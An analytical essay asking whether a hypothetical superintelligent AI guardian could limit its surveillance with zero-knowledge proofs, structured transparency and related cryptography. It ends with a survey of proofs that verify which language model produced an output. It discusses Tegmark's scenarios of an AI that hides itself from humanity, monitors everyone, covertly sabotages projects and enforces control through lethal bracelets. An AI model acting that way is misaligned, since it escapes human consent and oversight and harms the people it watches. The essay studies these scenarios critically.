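# Structured Transparency and Cryptographic Verification: Whether an AI Guardian Must Be Open to Watch Less

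## The argument that a hidden guardian would have to watch more

Several methods from cryptography and computer engineering let one party check a single fact about another without seeing everything else. With a zero-knowledge proof, for example, a customer can prove to a shop that she is over 18 without revealing her name or date of birth. A secure enclave, a protected part of a processor, can run an agreed check on private records and release only the result. Structured transparency is the wider framework of arranging information flows so that only specified parties learn specified information, and only for specified uses.

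People usually discuss these methods in connection with governments and companies, but they also bear on the more speculative question of whether people should know that a guardian exists. A guardian here is a hypothetical superintelligent AI, far more capable than any human, that protects humanity from catastrophe and has to observe people or machines to do so. One argument for openness is that the methods need the cooperation of those being observed, and only a guardian that people know about can ask for it, so a hidden guardian would have to look at everything instead.

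### Two guardians

The physicist Max Tegmark (2017), in *Life 3.0*, describes both a hidden guardian, which conceals its existence from those it protects, and an open guardian, whose existence and role are public knowledge. The hidden guardian is his "protector god", which is nearly all-knowing and all-powerful and intervenes only in ways that leave people feeling in charge of their own lives. Its nudges look like luck. Had it existed in the 1930s, it might have arranged a fatal stroke for Hitler. Ariel Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, a short guide to the book for the Future of Life Institute, notes that it hides well enough for many humans to doubt its existence. The open guardian is Tegmark's "benevolent dictator", which runs society and enforces a worldwide ban on harming people, making weapons and building a rival superintelligence.

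Under Tegmark's dictator, everyone wears a security bracelet that can monitor, sedate and even kill the wearer, and his protector god closely monitors all human activity. So the idea that an open guardian would watch less doesn't come from Tegmark. If anything, his "gatekeeper" scenario suggests the opposite. The gatekeeper exists only to stop anyone from building a second superintelligence. It uses the least intrusive surveillance needed for that purpose, and its sabotage of forbidden projects may go virtually unnoticed. Tegmark doesn't say how such light surveillance would work, so the scenario shows at most that a quiet guardian that watches sparingly is conceivable.

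### Why a guardian needs information

A guardian that only punished people afterwards would be of little use against the worst cases. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would happen if somebody discovered an easy way to destroy a city using materials that anyone can get. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use it whatever the penalty, which is over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Since punishment wouldn't deter them, somebody would have to catch them while they prepare, which requires knowing about the preparations. How much the guardian would need to know depends on how long the weapon takes to deploy, how visible the steps are, and whether an observer can tell them apart from innocent activities.

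Bostrom illustrates this with open mass surveillance, in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones around their neck. Such a system collects far more information than its purpose requires. A guardian watching for engineered diseases needs to know, for example, whether anyone in a building is growing a dangerous pathogen, but it doesn't need to hear the residents' conversations. A narrow claim is a precise statement of this kind, checked without revealing anything else.

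Evidence for a narrow claim tends to come with a lot of other information. A driver's licence proves the holder's age but also shows her name and address. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) point out in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* that an age-restricted venue would not accept just the date of birth cut out of the card. The other details on the card help make the date believable.

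### Collecting less, or doing less with the data

A watcher is whoever wants to know something, and the watched party is the person, company or state it wants to know it about. A use limit restricts what the watcher does with data it already has, while a collection limit restricts what data it obtains. In a talk on surveillance at the 2018 Effective Altruism Global conference, Ben Garfinkel used the example of a traveller's bag that may contain a bomb. If a police officer opens the bag but the rules forbid her to record or mention anything except a bomb, she is working under a use limit. She still sees the medicines and letters inside. If she instead brings a trained dog that barks only at explosives, she is working under a collection limit. With an accurate dog, she learns whether the bag contains explosives without seeing anything else in it.

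People trust a use limit less because the watcher still has the data. Trask and colleagues call this the copy problem. Once someone shares information, the recipient controls how it is used, and the main barriers to misuse are the law and social sanctions. But a use limit can be stronger than a promise. *Security without Dystopia*, an essay on structured transparency, describes systems that allow only a fixed number of queries, seal historical records, or require several keyholders to approve a sensitive search. One of its designs gives AI systems access to rich data inside a secure boundary but lets them report only specific threats.

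Under that design, human investigators learn little, but the AI inside the boundary still receives the data. A guardian would be that AI, which makes the design an awkward model for it. A hidden guardian could perhaps adopt similar limits on how it uses data, but the argument for openness concerns the data it collects.

### The four premises

No author appears to have made the whole argument. It is a reconstruction from several literatures, which supply the picture of the hidden guardian, the cryptographic methods, and the experience of states that check up on one another. Most writing that joins such methods to AI also runs in the opposite direction, with people checking on AI. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, for instance, propose them for the external scrutiny and auditing of AI. Here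 an AI checks on people. The premises are:

1. Participation: a watcher can check a narrow claim without exposing the rest only if whoever holds the information carries out part of the procedure.
2. Knowledge: nobody can carry out that part without knowing that there is a verifier and what it is checking, and agreeing to the check.
3. Concealment: a hidden guardian cannot reveal itself or its questions.
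4. Benefit: an open guardian can use the methods, and would then need to collect less.

The conclusion is that only an open guardian can limit its surveillance in this way.

The first three premises imply that a hidden guardian cannot use the methods, and the fourth implies that it therefore loses the reduction in collection they allow. The reasoning seems valid, but to conclude that a hidden guardian has to watch more, one must also assume that no other method would reduce its collection as much. An open guardian that can collect less may also choose not to, as the dictator with its bracelets illustrates.

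Arms control offers real-world support for the first two premises. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, sort ten ways of checking on a country's AI development by whose help they require. Five need no approval from the country under suspicion: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers need its approval. The remaining two, location tracking and automatic reporting by the chips themselves, need agreements that include the major hardware manufacturers. An outside watcher may be able to spot a large data centre by its heat or power consumption, but Wasil and colleagues warn that coarse energy measurements may reveal only large violations. Inspectors have to go inside to read training records or review code.

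The same field also raises a difficulty for premise 1. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the first few nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union were verified only by national technical means, which are state-owned instruments, such as satellites and radar, that work from a distance. A satellite that counts missiles is checking a fairly narrow claim, and it can do so without help from the state it observes. Cooperation still improves the check, and *Security without Dystopia* recounts that the two powers agreed to expose the contents of their missile silos to satellites. Similarly, a sniffer dog can detect explosives by their scent whether or not the owner of the bag cooperates. Premise 1 therefore cannot hold for every narrow claim. It is more likely to hold where outsiders cannot detect the evidence on their own, as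 with a date of birth or the contents of an encrypted file.

Premise 2 combines three conditions, and some can be met without the others. A visitor who hands over her passport at a government building knows about the check and agrees to it, but may not know what the clerk looks up. Someone other than the person described, such as a bank or a phone company, may also hold the information, and then it is not obvious whose knowledge and agreement the premise requires.

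Premise 3 depends on how well the guardian must hide. Tegmark's protector god lets some preventable suffering happen so that its existence doesn't become too obvious. He compares it to the British codebreakers at Bletchley Park, who knew of German submarine attacks in advance and intervened in only a fraction of them to protect their secret. If a watcher can reveal itself by acting on information, it can presumably also reveal itself by asking for information. A commentary from the ACLU, the American civil-liberties organisation, makes the related point that spying with a technology unknown to its target works only while the technology stays secret. But the protector god can tolerate rumours, since it only keeps many people in doubt. Premise 3 is close to true by definition for a guardian that must leave no trace, and less secure for one that can tolerate suspicion.

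Garfinkel's talk includes a good example for premise 4. Police know that one person robbed three banks and want to find out whose phone was near all three. Traditionally, they would collect the records of all three cell towers, which cover tens of thousands of people, and search for a name that appears in each. A cryptographic protocol from 2014 gives them only the names common to all three lists, perhaps one or two. Bostrom is cautiously hopeful about doing this on a larger scale. He suggests that there might be no fundamental barrier to a surveillance system that is highly effective at its official function and also somewhat resistant to abuse, though he leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it.

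Openness can also lead to more intrusion. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) report that many of the ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible, and that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often substitute for them. A known inspector can ask for such an inspection, which reveals much more than a cryptographic proof. A superintelligence might well solve the engineering problems, but the people it watches would still need a reason to trust the tools it offered.

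The four premises leave out the effect of believing one is watched. Bostrom mentions, as one harm of surveillance, that people who believe everything they do is on record may become guarded and conventional. Because this harm comes from the belief, a hidden guardian could collect far more than an open one and still cause less of it. Someone who cares mainly about how freely people live could therefore accept all four premises and prefer the guardian to stay hidden.

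### The cryptographic basics

Whether premises 1 and 2 hold depends on how particular protocols work, and those protocols share a few building blocks.

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Trask and colleagues compare it to a sealed envelope, which lets the postal service deliver a letter without inspecting the contents. In public-key encryption, anyone can lock a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can open it. Encryption does not show that the hidden message is true. It also would not necessarily keep much from a guardian with sensors everywhere because, as Bostrom observes, authorities who can see what people type do not need to crack ciphers.

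A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits, called the data's hash. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing one letter gives a hash that looks unrelated. The function is easy to compute, but nobody can feasibly recover an unpredictable input from its hash or find two inputs with the same hash.

This makes it possible to build a commitment, a published value that fixes a hidden message so that its author can reveal it later but not change it. Write H for the hash function and m for the message. The author picks a long random number r and publishes

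c = H(r, m).

She opens the commitment by revealing r and m, and anyone can then recompute the hash and compare it with c. She cannot switch to another message, because she would need a second input with the same hash. The random number protects a message that others could guess. A century contains only about 36,500 birth dates, so if she had published H(m) alone, a reader could hash every date and look for the match.

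To create a digital signature, the signer uses a private key to compute it from the message. Anyone with the matching public key can then check, without contacting the signer, that the private key produced the signature and that nobody has altered the message since. A hidden guardian that came across a signed birth certificate could therefore verify it without anyone noticing. But checking an ordinary signature requires the whole signed message, so the guardian would read the entire certificate to learn one fact from it.

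In a proof protocol, a prover shows that a claim is true and a verifier checks it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) takes these terms from computer security, tracing them to 1985 work by Goldwasser and colleagues, and applies them to a company or government that wants to prove it complies with a set of rules. The prover holds a witness, the secret information that makes the claim true. If a customer claims to a shop that she is over 18, the witness might be her birth date with an official signature on it. She needs the witness to construct a zero-knowledge proof, which the shop can check without seeing the date.

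## Structured transparency: deciding who may learn what

A shop that checks a proof of age learns just one fact about the customer because somebody decided beforehand that the shop should learn only that. Trask and colleagues treat deciding what may be learned and enforcing that decision as parts of one task. They call the aim structured transparency, a name proposed by Eric Drexler, who wrote *Security without Dystopia*. They define a system's structured transparency as the degree to which it meets standards, set in advance, for who may know which facts, when, and for what use.

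An election is a simple example. Its designers might want the public to know the true vote count but only the voter to know how she voted, and a secret ballot achieves both. People have cast secret ballots since classical antiquity, so the definition covers much that involves no computing.

Trask and colleagues draw on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech, for what the standards should be. According to this theory, people care less about restricting information than about whether it flows appropriately, and each social setting, such as medicine or politics, has its own norms for what is appropriate. *Lessons from Our Privacy Opportunity*, part of a course by the privacy technology non-profit OpenMined, gives the example of medical data. A patient can properly share it with a doctor to get a diagnosis, but the same data shouldn't go to her employer.

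The theory is hard to apply to a hidden guardian, because norms of this kind develop among people who know roughly who receives what. No society has norms for passing information to a guardian it doesn't know about, so the guardian would have to borrow norms from elsewhere, perhaps from policing. Trask and colleagues don't try to settle which flows are ideal, since communities with different values will disagree. Most of their paper is about how to achieve a chosen flow.

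Structured transparency is harder to achieve for some information flows than for others. Sending a message is the easiest case, because the carrier never needs to read it. Services such as personalised film recommendations are harder, because the provider traditionally has to see the data to compute anything from it. The hardest flows are those where the party doing the computing also wants to learn something, either a general trend or a single fact among many records. A guardian looking for one secret weapons laboratory is trying to learn a single fact of this kind.

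### The five components

Trask and colleagues divide the enforcement of a flow into five components and illustrate them with a letter:

- Input privacy means that others can process information without seeing it. The envelope lets the postal service carry the letter unread.
- Output privacy means that the recipient cannot infer more from the result than the sender intended. The writer protects it by leaving sensitive matters out of the letter.
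- Input verification lets the recipient check that the information comes from a source she trusts, as a signature does.
- Output verification lets her check what happened to the information on the way. A wax seal shows that nobody tampered with the letter.
- Flow governance determines who can change the arrangement. Its counterpart is a safe with a combination lock that only the recipient can open.

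The safe is a poor illustration of flow governance, which is supposed to guarantee to everyone with a legitimate interest in the information that it will continue to be used as intended. A lock that only the recipient can open gives the sender no such guarantee. Open University's teaching page *Structured Transparency* has a better illustration, a safe with a separate lock for each interested party, so that nobody can change the rules unless all of them bring their keys. This arrangement is also far more demanding, because it gives the watched party a veto.

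Input privacy and output privacy are easy to confuse. Suppose a firm publishes the average salary of a ten-person team, then publishes it again after one person leaves. If the firm computed both averages on encrypted data, nobody saw an individual salary, so input privacy held. But output privacy failed, because anyone can multiply the first average by ten and the second by nine, then subtract to get the salary of the person who left.

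The main technical remedy is differential privacy, which adds a controlled amount of random noise to the answer. Write M for the noisy procedure, D and D′ for any two databases that differ in one person's record, and S for any set of possible answers. The procedure is ε-differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

When ε is small, every answer is almost equally likely with or without a particular person's record, so the answer reveals little about that person. This would suit a guardian tracking how fast an infection is spreading, but not one searching for the single person building a weapon, because the noise hides any one person's effect on the answer.

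### Proving one's age without the rest of the licence

A bar must turn away anyone under 18. Ideally, it learns only whether a customer is old enough, and the licensing authority doesn't learn where she drinks. OpenMined's *Limitations of Information Flows* points out that the bartender doesn't need her date of birth, since it makes no difference whether she is 19 or 49. But a card that said only "over 18" would be as hard to believe as a date of birth cut out of a licence.

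Bluemke and colleagues describe cryptographic tools that could, in principle, solve this problem by verifying a single attribute. In one approach, the licensing authority signs her date of birth when it issues the licence, and her phone stores the signed date. At the bar, the phone computes a zero-knowledge proof that the authority signed the date and that the date is at least 18 years ago.

The authority's signature provides input verification, and input privacy holds because the date never leaves the phone. Checking the proof gives the bar output verification, since a valid proof shows that the phone made the comparison correctly.

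Output privacy takes more care. A single yes or no tells the bar very little, but a bar that could choose the cut-off date could keep asking with different dates until it found her exact date of birth. Each answer can halve the range of possible dates, so sixteen answers are enough to pick out one date from 65,536, which is more than the number of days in a century. Somebody therefore has to decide in advance what the bar may ask and how often, which is a matter of flow governance. Her phone could, for instance, refuse every question except the one the law requires.

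Unlike the card, the proof also gives the bartender no way to check that it belongs to the person presenting it. Bluemke and colleagues note that a bartender compares the description on the licence with the person who hands it over. A 16-year-old who had borrowed her sister's phone could use a bare proof of age, so the system needs a substitute for the photograph, such as a fingerprint lock.

### Copying, bundling and oversight

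Her date of birth stays on the phone because once she hands over a copy, she loses control of it. This is the copy problem, and Trask and colleagues hold that nobody can ever truly solve it. OpenMined explains that computers operate by making copies, so only very invasive software could stop their owners from copying something. The entertainment industry tried with digital rights management, software that prevents a computer from playing files its owner hasn't bought. It is controversial because it lets a central authority control what people do with their own devices. Trask and colleagues add that the copy problem arguably should not be solved, and OpenMined likewise notes that the freedom to copy whatever they store protects people as well as exposing them.

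The available tools avoid the problem by not handing over a copy. A researcher who wants to know the mean weight of newborns in a city can send the calculation to the hospital and get back a number, while the records stay at the hospital. A guardian has an especially strong reason to work this way, because once a superintelligence has read a file, it is hard to see how it could convince anyone that it had kept no copy.

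The bundling problem is that people often cannot share one piece of information without sharing others. Sometimes this is because of the format. A hospital, for example, would struggle to remove everything personal from an MRI scan without spoiling it for cancer researchers. In other cases, as with the licence, the extra details make the important one believable. Bundling is a serious problem in surveillance. OpenMined gives the example of a home security camera that records every passer-by and dog to capture the perhaps 0.01 per cent of footage that matters.

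OpenMined also describes artificial bundling, in which a powerful party could separate the information but prefers not to. For example, a website may demand an email address before showing an article. An open guardian could also bundle information this way, even when it has the tools to ask for less.

Appointing an overseer could address both problems, but it adds another party who could misuse the data. Trask and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem. In OpenMined's example, a student uses medical records for research. Her supervisor can prevent misuse by keeping the records on his own machine and watching what she does there, but he could then misuse them himself, so the university has to watch him, and somebody has to watch the university. Output verification offers a way out of this regress by letting an auditor run agreed tests on hidden data, see only the results and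 confirm that the tests ran correctly.

### What changed in 2024

In 2024 Trask, Garfinkel, Allan Dafoe, Drexler and others published a revised version of *Structured transparency*. The original 2020 abstract listed copying, bundling and recursive oversight side by side and described these barriers as less fundamental than they often appear. The revision makes copying the central problem and treats the other two as making it worse. It also renames recursive oversight "recursive enforcement", a phrase that already appeared in parts of the 2020 text.

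The revision's abstract says that the copy problem is not solvable, but its introduction says only that it cannot "presently" be solved. The weaker claim seems easier to defend, since the difficulty comes partly from how present computers work. The revision also notes that the problem grows quickly with the number of collaborators. If each of n parties must trust every other party with its data, there are n(n − 1) trust relationships, or 6 for three parties and 90 for ten.

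One addition is the edit problem, which Bluemke and colleagues had already described in 2023. Whoever stores information may alter it before passing it on, and the recipient can't tell. This matters a great deal to a guardian that relies on cooperation, because someone hiding a weapon has a strong reason to supply false records. Signatures from an independent source help, as with the date of birth, but only for facts that the source has certified. A hidden guardian has a small advantage, since people who don't know about it won't falsify records to deceive it, though they may well do so to deceive the police.

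The 2020 paper presented the tools mainly as a way to ease trade-offs over privacy, whereas the 2024 revision, *Structured transparency*, covers collaboration in general, including worries about security, intellectual property and competition. In its account, each party stays out if it expects sharing to do it more harm than good. This fits hospitals and companies well but a guardian's surveillance badly, because the people being watched may have no way to stay out. The 2020 definition does not require willing participants, although someone who started from the 2024 version could easily conclude that structured transparency always does.

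### Who has to act

The table below shows who usually has to do what for each component. The data holder may be the watched party herself or a custodian, meaning a third party, such as a phone company, that keeps records about her.

| Component | Data holder | Watcher | Third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Encrypts the data or computes on it locally | Takes part in the protocol, or uses a sensor that picks up little else | Sometimes runs part of the computation |
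| Output privacy | Restricts or blurs the answer before releasing it | Can blur results before passing them on | Usually nothing |
| Input verification | Presents signed data, or a proof based on it | Checks the signature or proof | Signs the data, often years earlier |
| Output verification | Proves that it ran the agreed computation | Checks the proof | May audit on behalf of others |
| Flow governance | Agrees to the rules and to any change | Accepts limits that it cannot lift alone | May hold one of the keys |

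The data holder has a task in every row, which gives premise 1 some support. Garfinkel (2018) describes a typical case, a 2015 protocol for detecting tax fraud, which he believed the Estonian government had already used. The protocol compares the sales some companies report with the purchases others report and reveals only the discrepancies, so the tax office never collects the companies' private financial records. Such a protocol works only if someone who holds the records supplies them. The same is true of the search across phone-tower records in his talk.

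A hidden guardian could still do some of what the table lists alone. It could check signatures on documents it found and blur results before passing them on to others, although blurring would not limit what the guardian itself had learned. It could not achieve flow governance if that means an agreement with the people it watches, because they cannot agree to rules they have never heard of.

In output verification, the watcher can also be the prover. Garfinkel cites 2016 work by Joshua Kroll that uses zero-knowledge proofs to make algorithms accountable. A police force could prove to the public that it still follows a protocol the public approved, and that the protocol has certain properties, such as fairness in a formally defined sense, without publishing its details. This answers a common official excuse for secrecy, that people would evade the protocol if they knew how it worked. A hidden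 guardian could not use this method, because it has no publicly approved protocol and nobody to offer the proof to.

### The bomb-sniffing dog

The first row of the table contains an exception to premise 1, which says that a watcher can check a narrow claim without exposing the rest only if whoever holds the information carries out part of the procedure. Trask and colleagues include bomb-sniffing dogs among their examples of structured transparency. An officer learns from the dog whether a bag is safe and nothing else about its contents, and the bag's owner takes no part in the check.

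Premise 1 is therefore false for narrow sensors, which are animals or instruments that respond to one kind of evidence and pass on little else. A smoke alarm can reveal a fire in a bedroom without recording who sleeps there. In principle, a hidden guardian could put a detector for one dangerous pathogen in a building's ventilation and learn only whether the pathogen was present, without cryptography or anyone's help.

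Such sensors cannot detect evidence that leaves no physical trace, and they make mistakes. In Garfinkel's example, the officer opens the bag when the dog barks. Suppose one bag in a million contains a bomb and the dog wrongly barks at one harmless bag in a hundred. For every bomb, officers would then search about 10,000 innocent travellers' bags, and each search would expose everything inside.

The traveller does contribute her attention, though. Garfinkel calls the dog a fairly accountable form of surveillance because the bag's owner can tell that the officer used a dog and did not rifle through the bag. She can also hear whether the dog barked, so the officer cannot easily invent an alarm. Her presence gives her grounds for believing the search was narrow, though it doesn't make the search narrower. A hidden detector in an air duct might collect just as little, but the residents would have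 no such grounds, and if they found it they might reasonably take it for a microphone.

Garfinkel extends the comparison to software that examines data and alerts a human only when something looks suspicious. The analogy is weaker there because a dog cannot describe the rest of what it smells, while software has usually received a full copy of the data before it decides what to report. A guardian would offer the same benefit as the dog only if its sensors discarded irrelevant information before any of it reached the guardian.

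### Ideal for whom

A flow can satisfy all the technical requirements and still harm people. Trask and colleagues imagine a malevolent actor who preserves input and output privacy by training an algorithm on people's online activity under perfect encryption and applying differential privacy, then uses the insights to manipulate those same people. Even a narrow flow can do harm. A government could use the same kind of one-word answer that the bar needs to find out whether each citizen belonged to a banned church.

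Trask and colleagues call the tools "morally agnostic" and say one must always ask "ideal for whom?", because the people with the power to design an information flow may have very different ideals from those who must live with it. Open University similarly warns that privacy tools do not settle whether a flow is ethical.

A hidden guardian would decide alone which claims to check, and people couldn't object to questions they didn't know it was asking. They could object if the guardian were open, but Tegmark's benevolent dictator, which is open, could hear every objection and still make people wear the bracelets. To change what it collected, people would need some control over the flow of information, such as a key to one of the locks on the Open University's safe.

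## Zero-knowledge proofs: why the holder of the secret must act

The age check at the bar relies on a kind of proof that Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff defined in 1985. They treated a proof as an exchange of messages between a prover and a verifier. Either may make random choices, and at the end the verifier accepts or rejects the claim.

A conversation of this kind must meet three conditions to count as a zero-knowledge proof. It is complete if an honest prover with a true claim can convince an honest verifier. It is sound if a prover with a false claim has only a very small chance of succeeding, whatever she sends, which protects the bar from a 16-year-old with a doctored phone. It is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns only that the claim is true, so curious bar staff can't use the exchange to find out anything else about the customer.

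### What "learns nothing" means

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff asked whether the verifier could have written her conversation with the prover herself, because nobody could list everything she might learn from it and rule out each item. If she could have produced an equally realistic record without the prover, the real conversation gave her nothing she couldn't already get. The program that writes the imitation is called a simulator. It receives the claim but not the prover's witness.

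To state this exactly, write x for the claim, w for the witness and z for whatever the verifier already knows. Let V* be any verifier with feasible computing power, including one that breaks the rules, and let View(V*, x, w, z) be everything it sees while talking to the prover. The protocol is zero-knowledge if for every V* there is a feasible program Sim such that, for every true claim x with witness w and for every z,

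View(V*, x, w, z) ≈ Sim(x, z).

The witness appears only on the left. Both sides are random, so the symbol ≈ compares their probabilities. The protocol is perfectly zero-knowledge if the probabilities are identical, and statistically zero-knowledge if they differ so little that even unlimited computing power would hardly help to tell the two sides apart. Computational zero knowledge is weaker because it requires only that no feasible test can tell them apart. A perfect or statistical guarantee is preferable when the verifier is superintelligent, because such a verifier might be able to run tests that are infeasible for everyone else.

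The simulator also receives z, so the guarantee covers verifiers that already know a great deal. The guarantee doesn't stop them from combining the proven claim with what they know. Suppose a guardian had narrowed a customer's date of birth to two days, one on each side of the cut-off for turning 18. The guardian could then work out her date of birth from a perfect zero-knowledge proof that she is over 18.

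### Schnorr's protocol in small numbers

In 1989 the mathematician Claus Schnorr published a protocol that lets a prover show that she knows a secret number without revealing it. The protocol is simple enough to work through by hand.

All multiplication is modulo 23, meaning that we divide each result by 23 and keep the remainder. The powers of 2 are 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12 and 1, after which they repeat. This cycle has 11 members, so 2 has order 11, and exponents that differ by 11 give the same result. The prover's secret is the exponent w = 7. She publishes y = 13, which is the seventh power of 2, and claims to know the exponent that produces it.

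1. The prover picks a random number k = 3 and sends a = 2³ = 8.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge between 0 and 10, here e = 4.
3. The prover computes k + e·w = 3 + 4·7 = 31 and sends the remainder modulo 11, which is s = 9.
4. The verifier checks that 2^s = a·y^e. On the left, 2⁹ is 6. On the right, 13⁴ is 18, and 8·18 = 144, which also leaves 6.

The check works because 2^(k + e·w) is the same as 2^k multiplied by (2^w)^e, and those two factors are a and y^e.

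Someone who doesn't know the secret can guess the challenge before sending her first message and prepare an answer to fit, which will work one time in eleven. But she can't prepare for two different challenges. Suppose the prover, having sent 8, could answer the challenge 5 as well as the challenge 4. The answer would be 3 + 5·7 = 38, which is 5 modulo 11. Subtracting the earlier answer gives the secret, 5 − 9 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. In general, w = (s′ − s)/(e′ − e), so anyone who can answer two challenges after the same first message has enough information to compute w. Cryptographers call a protocol with this property a proof of knowledge. An honest prover must also choose a new k every time, because answering two different challenges with the same k would reveal w.

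With numbers this small, anyone can find the secret by counting along the list of powers. Real systems use primes hundreds of digits long, or a similar construction on elliptic curves, and allow so many possible challenges that guessing the right one is hopeless. Nobody knows a feasible way for an ordinary computer to work back from y to w at these sizes.

The simulator has to produce the record (8, 4, 9) without knowing the secret 7, so it works backwards. It picks the challenge 4 and the answer 9 at random, then computes the first message that makes the check succeed, which is a = 2⁹/13⁴ = 6/18 modulo 23. Dividing by 18 modulo 23 is the same as multiplying by 9, because 18·9 = 162 leaves a remainder of 1. So a = 6·9 = 54, which reduces to 8.

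The simulator can choose 11 challenges and 11 answers, giving 121 possible records, all equally likely. The real protocol produces the same 121 records with the same probabilities, since it has 11 choices of k and 11 of the challenge. Nobody could tell from the record alone whether it was genuine. A live conversation still convinces the verifier, because she saw the prover commit to 8 before anyone knew that the challenge would be 4. A stranger who finds the record later can't be sure this happened, though other designs produce proofs that anyone can check.

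This argument shows zero knowledge only against an honest verifier, who picks her challenge at random. A dishonest one could wait for the 8 and compute the challenge from it with a hash function. The simulator then couldn't pick the challenge first. It could keep guessing until it got a match, which would take about 11 attempts here but would be hopeless with full-sized numbers. Since nobody can easily work backwards through the hash, the record would also convince outsiders that the prover had taken part. One remedy is for the verifier to commit to her challenge before the prover sends anything. People who distrust a guardian would want a protocol with such a safeguard.

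### The witness dilemma

According to Premise 1, a narrow check needs the help of whoever has the information. Something close to this follows from the definition of a zero-knowledge proof.

A guardian that wants to check a claim but doesn't have the witness needs somebody who does, unless public information already settles the claim. Suppose the guardian had a method for making valid proofs of true claims from public information alone. By soundness, the method would almost always fail on false claims, so the guardian could find out whether the claim was true by running the method and seeing whether a valid proof came out. Public information would therefore be enough to settle the claim. Anyone can test whether a published number is prime without a prover's help, but public information doesn't settle a claim about a date of birth stored on a phone.

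The simulator doesn't remove the need for the holder of the secret to act. It can produce valid-looking records of Schnorr's protocol for any public value, including one whose secret exponent nobody has known, so a guardian would learn nothing from such records, however many it had.

If the guardian does have the witness, it can make the proof, but it has already read the date of birth that the proof was supposed to hide from it. It might still use a proof to limit what others learn. For example, it could show a court that a suspect's file contains a certain payment without handing over the file, but the guardian would already have collected the whole file.

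So a watcher needs the holder's help unless it has the witness, in which case it already has the secret that the proof was meant to keep private. Greater intelligence doesn't remove this dilemma, although it could let the guardian find the witness itself. A guardian that could work back from y to w at full size would recover many secrets from published values without asking for them, and would also have exposed everything those secrets protect.

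The conclusion is narrower than premise 1 in that it covers proofs but not sensors. A sniffer dog needs no witness because it can smell the evidence in the air. The conclusion also requires only that someone with the witness act. The licensing authority has the customer's date of birth, as does her phone, so the argument so far leaves open whether she has to know about the check.

Soundness causes a further difficulty for a guardian looking for wrongdoers. An innocent laboratory can prove that its records contain no order for a forbidden material, but a guilty one with accurate records can't, so it will presumably refuse. A refusal is informative only if the guardian asks many laboratories and the innocent ones usually answer, and the guardian could hardly ask that many in secret.

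### Valid proofs from false records

A valid proof shows that a claim is true of the data that went into it, but not that the data are accurate. If the laboratory leaves an order for a dangerous material out of its records, it can produce a valid proof that nothing in the records matches a list of dangerous materials, even though the material is in its freezer.

Suppliers' signatures would stop the laboratory from altering an invoice, but it could still buy from a supplier who doesn't sign invoices. The bar relies on the licensing authority to have recorded the date of birth correctly. Most zero-knowledge proofs start from a file, but physicists have proposed a similar method for nuclear warheads that tests the object itself.

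### Proving which language model gave an answer

A guardian concerned about dangerous AI might want to know which models companies are running, and proving this takes far more arithmetic than Schnorr's protocol. Several groups have built systems, usually for commercial reasons, that prove a given language model produced a given answer. The customer of an online model sees only text and can't tell whether the provider has substituted a cheaper model, while the provider wants to keep secret its model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that the model learned in training.

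The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, then proves that the committed weights turn the customer's prompt into the answer. The weights are the main part of the witness, so the dilemma applies here too. A watcher with a copy of the weights could run the model again and compare the answers, but it would then have the provider's most valuable secret.

Checking such a proof can take much less work than repeating the computation, because the verifier checks equations at random points. Two different polynomials of degree d agree in at most d places, just as two different straight lines cross at most once. If the verifier picks a point at random from an enormous set, a false equation will almost certainly fail there. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a standard tool of this kind, the sumcheck protocol, which checks a claimed sum of 2^n terms in n rounds. The chance that a false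 sum passes is at most n·d divided by the number of possible challenges. For about a billion terms (n = 30), with d = 3 and the roughly 2^124 challenges that Solberg's own system allows, that chance is below one in 10^35.

The equations have to be exact, but ordinary language models use rounded decimal arithmetic. Solberg explains that the results can change with the order in which the hardware adds the numbers. A small change can alter one word and then every word after it. Solberg's system and Anthropic's therefore prove the output of a whole-number version of the model. The proofs also use modular arithmetic, in which different numbers can count as equal, as 144 and 6 do modulo 23. A cheating prover might exploit an equation that holds modulo a prime but is false for ordinary numbers. Solberg rules this out by proving that every intermediate value stays within a limited range.

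Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *zkGPT*, proved the output of GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. They report speeds nearly 185 and 279 times those of two systems from the previous year. *NANOZK* (2026) splits a model of similar size into layers and proves each one separately, which keeps the proofs very small. It also offers a way to choose which layers to check when proving all of them would be impractical, but a provider could then cheat in the unchecked layers. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, prove every token (a word or part of a word) of an answer. They call zkGPT a partial implementation that handles a single token, but this is a competitor's assessment, since many of them work at Lagrange Labs, which develops DeepProve.

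Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released the much larger FlashProve on 2 November 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the company tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. That model has 400 billion parameters, or weights, but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) cites Anthropic's statement that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. That is about 0.02 tokens a second, compared with 110 for FlashProve.

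All the performance figures in the table are the developers' own.

| System | Figures from | Model | Reported performance | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | Qu and colleagues | GPT-2 | Under 25 seconds to prove | One token, according to DeepProve's developers |
| NANOZK | *NANOZK* | GPT-2 scale | 43 seconds to prove; 6.9 KB proof; 23 milliseconds to check | May cover only some layers of larger models |
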